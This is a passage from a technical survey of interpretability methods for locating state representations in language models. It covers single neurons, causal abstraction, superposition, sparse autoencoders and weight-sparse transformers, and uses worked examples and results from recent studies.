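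To show that a model uses a suspected parity neuron, a researcher has to show that changing the neuron's activation can steer the model from "odd" to "even". They also have to show that the neuron's normal activations have this effect, and that the same change in other neurons or layers doesn't work just as well.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Swapping one set of neurons tests a single step of a computation. Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole hypothesised algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a series of variables, matches each variable to part of the model, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the model.

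For the dial, one possible algorithm computes each state from the previous state and the next turn. If we change the state after turn 2 from 1 to 2, the later states become 0 and 2. Another algorithm separately adds up all the turns so far at each position, so changing its result after turn 2 has no effect on the later ones. Both algorithms give the same answers on every normal input, but different answers after this change. This kind of test can help show whether a model carries a state forward or recomputes it.

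The result also depends on how the researcher matches variables to the model. In the strictest version, each variable has a separate set of neurons. A looser version transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, swaps some of the transformed values, and then reverses the transformation. Researchers usually use a linear function, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

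Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm without such a restriction. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough function can then recognise the input from the activations, work out the value of each variable, and choose new activations that produce the required answer. Like an overly flexible probe, the function does the computation that the test was supposed to find in the model.

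Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights. They used the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues. They could also match the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. As training progressed, a simpler function was enough for a perfect match, so the function's complexity may itself be informative. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

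This argument doesn't apply when each variable is mapped to a single neuron, because there is no transformation that could do the computation. The researcher chooses only which neuron represents each variable and which activations correspond to each value. Some of the problem could return if each variable is mapped to a large set of neurons and the rule for reading them can be arbitrarily complicated. A search through many neurons can still produce a match by chance, so the swaps also have to work on held-out prompts.

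The restriction makes a positive result more convincing but a negative one less so. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried to change which name GPT-2 treated as coming first by patching along a direction in a single attention head in layer 8. The accuracy was 0% for every head they tried, but patching along a direction in the residual stream just after that layer reached about 70%. If swapping single neurons also fails, the model may still follow the hypothesised algorithm, with each variable spread over many neurons.

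## Is a single neuron the right unit to look at?

Testing one neuron at a time can miss a state that the model spreads over several neurons, and it can make a neuron look more specific than it is. Both problems come from superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers can address them by testing sets of neurons, by training a second network to separate the features, or by training the model itself so that its neurons are easier to interpret.

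### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations m₁ and m₂, and has to represent three features. It can use the pair of activations as a code, with (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A later layer can then recover each feature with one ReLU neuron:

A = ReLU(m₁ − m₂), B = ReLU(m₂ − m₁), C = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1)

| Features present | m₁ | m₂ | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
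|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The code works perfectly when only one feature is present. When A and B are both present, their activations add up to (1, 1), so the later layer detects C instead. When A and C are both present, C comes out twice as strong as it should. These errors are called interference, and they matter less when features are rare. If A and B occur independently, each at 1% of positions, they coincide at only one position in 10,000, so the model loses little by sharing the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* also describes a small network that was trained to calculate absolute values and could compute with features stored this way.

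States are especially easy to store like this, because an object is in only one state at a time. If A, B and C are the three positions of the dial, they never occur together, so they don't interfere. Giving each position its own neuron would therefore have little benefit. In principle, seven on-or-off neurons could distinguish all 120 orders of five objects, since they have 128 possible combinations.

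### Missed states and misleading matches

If the dial's three positions are equally common, neuron 1 is active at every A and every C. As a test for A, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, compared with an F1 of 0.5 for always answering "yes". Neuron 2 scores the same for B, and both neurons score the same for C. A researcher who tested the neurons separately would find none that identifies a single position, although the two together identify all three. A sparse probe that reads both neurons would succeed, because m₁ − m₂ is above 0.5 only for A and m₁ + m₂ is above 1.5 only for C.

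Rare states may be harder to find. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports on small networks trained to store 1,000 features in far fewer dimensions. The networks represented frequent features better. Each feature's vector usually had a length close to 1 or 0, so the networks mostly either stored a feature or dropped it. If language models behave similarly, a state that is rare in the training text, such as a bracket depth of nine, may not be represented at all.

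Superposition can also make a neuron match a feature better on a narrow dataset than on broader text. Suppose A now means "odd" in a parity problem and C means that the text is a legal document. On a dataset of binary strings, C never occurs, so neuron 1 matches "odd" with an F1 of 1. On a broader collection of text, where A occurs at 1% of positions and C at 4%, the same neuron has a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Testing on held-out binary strings would not reveal this, because C never occurs in them either. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found failed on ordinary text for the same reason.

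### One neuron, three meanings

A narrow dataset can mislead even someone who reads examples carefully. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took BERT's last-layer summary vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of this vector, not feed-forward neurons. For each dimension they examined, they read the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest values.

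Among questions from Quora, dimension 221 had its highest values on those about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase or pocket. Each set on its own would have suggested a clear meaning for the dimension. Across the four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per dimension.

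Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the researchers had picked it at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single dimensions, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions. Both found one in 14% of the sets picked at random.

The researchers think there are three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to another. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top ten tend to resemble each other whether or not the direction has a meaning. Third, people are good at finding patterns, and some of the annotators found far more than others.

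Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single dataset, for 23–30% of the pairs of word and dimension, the word became steadily more or less common as the dimension's value rose, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

Feed-forward neurons may be less prone to this illusion. A random direction did as well as a single dimension, as we would expect if the dimensions of a hidden vector have little meaning of their own, and feed-forward neurons are more likely to have such meaning. But a neuron can still respond to different things in different kinds of text, so a researcher with a candidate parity neuron should also test it on text other than binary strings, such as stories about a light switch and code that repeatedly flips a variable between true and false.

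### Separating the features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on activations recorded from a model whose own weights stay fixed. For an activation vector x, a basic SAE calculates its features, f, and then uses them to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W, b and c are learned weights, and dᵢ is the direction for feature i. The SAE usually has many more features than x has entries. Training brings x̂ close to x while penalising the SAE for using many features at once.

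The three ReLU formulas for A, B and C already form an SAE for the two-neuron layer, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the activations are (1, 1), only the third feature is active, and the reconstruction is exact. Testing single SAE features would reveal all three positions of the dial, whereas testing single neurons revealed none.

The same SAE fails when A and C are both present. The activations (2, 1) give feature values of 1, 0 and 2. The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2), which is too high by 1 in each entry. Real SAEs leave errors too, which Arora and colleagues describe as uninterpretable. Any information about a state that an SAE fails to capture is in the error, where a search through the features won't find it.

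They also point out that SAE features split, and that they absorb one another. When a feature splits, several narrower features replace it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "odd" positions where the last input was 0, and another for those where it was 1. If the two kinds of position are equally common, each feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5, so neither matches "odd" well.

In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should activate. An SAE might have a feature for "odd" and another for "odd at the end of the string". At the last position, activating only the specific feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both, so the general feature doesn't activate even though the state is "odd". A researcher could easily mistake this for a failure of the model to track parity.

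SAEs are also less practical than neurons for following how a state's representation develops as the model trains. A researcher would need an SAE that works at every stage, whereas the neurons are always available.

### What "neuron" means in the 2025 benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that SAE features were no better than "neurons", by which it means any single dimensions of a hidden vector. In most of these tests the vector came from the residual stream, so the finding concerns coordinates rather than feed-forward neurons.

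The benchmark tests whether a method can find an intermediate variable and change it. One such variable is whether to carry a 1 in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry, but in 30 + 47 there isn't. If researchers run the model on 17 + 25 and replace only the carry with its value from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

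The simplest method swaps the whole vector. Another learns which coordinates of the vector to swap, and a third learns which SAE features to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses examples of the variable to learn new directions to swap. The table shows each method's score in its best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carried 1 | Country of a city |
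|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 84% | 65% | 64% |
| Selected coordinates | 82% | 58% | 59% |
| Selected SAE features | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| The whole vector | 72% | 45% | 53% |

SAE features did worse than coordinates on all three variables here, although they were occasionally a point or so ahead on Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs also performed poorly against simple methods on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering. The success of DAS suggests that a direction combining many coordinates is usually a better unit than individual coordinates. But DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted answers, and Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction trained this way can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

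The comparison is also weak evidence about single units, because every method except DAS could select as many coordinates or features as it needed. No method reliably found the carried 1. Results were no better than chance for Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success for Llama. The researchers suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may encode it in a way that no set of directions can capture. The first explanation would fit the account of Nikankin and colleagues, in which a model adds numbers using many partial patterns.

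### Feed-forward neurons against SAE features

Arora and colleagues compared actual feed-forward neurons with SAE features. They argue that earlier studies underrated neurons by measuring the layer's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. Measuring the activations before the output weights made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap with SAE features. A better method of choosing the neurons closed the rest.

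The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb in four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. A good circuit has to pass two tests:

- **Faithfulness**, as in the arithmetic studies, measures how well the circuit works on its own. Here it is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains, and it should be close to 1.
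- **Completeness** is the share that remains when the circuit's neurons have their average activations and the others are kept. Despite the name, it should be close to 0.

The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying how much its activation differed between the two sentences of a pair by how much a small change in that activation affected the answer. The older method averages this effect over a series of steps between the two activations. The newer method, RelP, needs only one calculation because it treats the attention pattern, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants.

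RelP also corrects for the multiplication in a gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the usual calculation credits 12 to each input, for a total of 24. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 12.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. SAE features did about equally well, although their circuits could also include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. The results were similar in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. However, the 200 neurons are sufficient only in the sense that the other feed-forward neurons can be set to their average values while the attention layers work as usual.

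The circuit also suggests how the model carries the subject's number to the verb. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was plural. One of them, neuron 4,140 in layer 17, was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, most of the important neurons were in the very late layers and responded to the form of the verb. So the model seems to represent the number with different neurons at different positions and use attention to move the information between positions. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied instead kept the number in the same unit from one word to the next.

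### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then looked for an intermediate step the model doesn't write down. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To reach "Austin" through the state, the model must first get from Dallas to Texas. An earlier study examined the same question in a different model, using features from a separately trained network.

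The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's top five answers. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Number of neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
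| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

They steered each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model answered with the capital of a different state. We would expect this kind of mistake if those neurons passed the identity of the state to later layers.

In 13 of the 23 cases, the neuron's activation was negative, and the researchers interpreted the neuron by what made it negative. A search for high activations alone would have missed more than half of the neurons.

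The researchers also steered one neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state. They take this as evidence that the model finds the capital in a separate internal step. But the neuron seems to control what kind of answer the model gives. It affects questions about many different states, so it doesn't itself record the intermediate result, which is the particular state.

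### How much the Dallas circuit shows

Selecting the neurons by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions seemed meaningful, and the six groups match the categories from the earlier study. The other 234 neurons also contributed to the answer, but the six groups don't explain how. The researchers also selected one multiplier per group from a wide range, which gave each group several chances to produce the expected change. A fairer test would fix the multiplier in advance and compare each group with neurons chosen at random from the other 234.

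Another language model generated 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron based on the text that activated it. A second model scored them by how well they predicted the neuron's activations. These descriptions can miss what a neuron does in a particular task.

Across 10,000 traced additions, one neuron separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, but its description was about the word "and" before items in a list. Selecting neurons by their descriptions would have excluded it from an arithmetic circuit. As in the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a unit's apparent meaning depended on the text used to examine it.

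However, the researchers measured that match using each neuron's estimated contribution to the top answers, not its activation. A neuron with a constant activation could therefore score well because of its value vector alone, as in Zhang and colleagues' classification. The result shows that these neurons help produce particular digits, but it is weaker evidence that their activations depend on the sum.

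The researchers also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Because these neurons were always active, the researchers concluded that they did not seem to provide task-specific information. That is reasonable if their activations hardly vary, but an always-active neuron can still have different activations for different states, such as 4 for "odd" and 2 for "even". Replacing each of the 12 with its average activation would show whether the variation mattered. The exclusion doesn't affect the steering results, since the neurons remained in the model.

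The "state" group had no effect on the top answer, even though each of its six neurons contributed enough to be in the circuit. Other neurons may do the same job, or the model may not need to represent that the question is about a state once it has identified Texas. The answer's probability may also have fallen without another answer overtaking it, or the descriptions may be wrong.

The evidence for steering whole groups of neurons comes only from the Dallas question. To test whether the Texas neurons belong to a general mechanism, a researcher could find the equivalent neurons for California and swap both groups' activations between the Dallas question and a matching one about a California city. If these neurons represent the intermediate state, the model should answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas question.

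### Training a model to have simpler neurons

Researchers can also train a model whose neurons have fewer connections, instead of looking for better units in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

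This also gives us more reason to treat the coordinates as meaningful units. Rotating the residual stream would make a difference here, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because it would usually turn the model's many zeros into nonzero numbers.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the model accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

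In one task, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Two feed-forward neurons in the first layer did most of the processing that a later attention head relied on. One was active at any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head used the first neuron to find the mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A single neuron therefore encoded the type of string, which is a simple state, but only at the position where the string began.

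In another task, the model had to track how deeply a list was nested. It used attention and a coordinate of the residual stream, not a feed-forward neuron. An attention head averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and wrote the result to the coordinate. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, for an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two, for an average of 0.2. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without any new brackets, its average falls to 0.05, so it looks flatter than the flat list.

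Gao and colleagues predicted this weakness from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Long nested lists also fooled ordinary models of similar capability. So the coordinate can match the nesting depth on short lists, and the model uses it. But the model recalculates the average at each position instead of updating a depth from one bracket to the next.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar capability. For models of the same size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones. Some neurons also remained polysemantic, especially in the circuits for more complex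 tasks.

To apply the method to existing models, the researchers trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned a translation between the two models' activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's activations to represent a different type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

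A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines even smaller units, individual weights. It reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary models tested.

### Choosing a unit for a state

A single neuron is the best unit when its activation tracks the state, or a clearly defined part of it, across several kinds of text, and swapping that activation alone changes the answer as predicted. The researcher can then use the neuron's weights to study what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. A single neuron is more likely to represent part of a state, such as which object comes first, than one of the 120 possible orders of five objects, because a model can represent the whole order by combining a few neurons that each represent a part.

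More often, a small set of neurons is a better choice. It can capture a code like the one for the dial, and swapping the whole set prevents one neuron in it from making up for another. Zhang and colleagues also found several neurons for each state in the models they trained. A researcher can start with one neuron and add others until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. If the set grows to hundreds of neurons, as it did for verb agreement, it may still identify what the model uses, but it no longer gives a simple description of how the model represents the state.

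Learned features are most useful when a state is spread over too many neurons to examine. The right kind depends on whether the researcher knows what the states are. In a puzzle with a known list of states, the researcher can use labels to learn a direction for each state, and on MIB such directions did better than SAE features. An SAE needs no labels, so it suits open-ended reasoning better, where nobody can list the states in advance. Before searching the SAE's features, the researcher should replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check that the model can still do the task. If it can't, the SAE has lost something the model needs, which could be the state itself.
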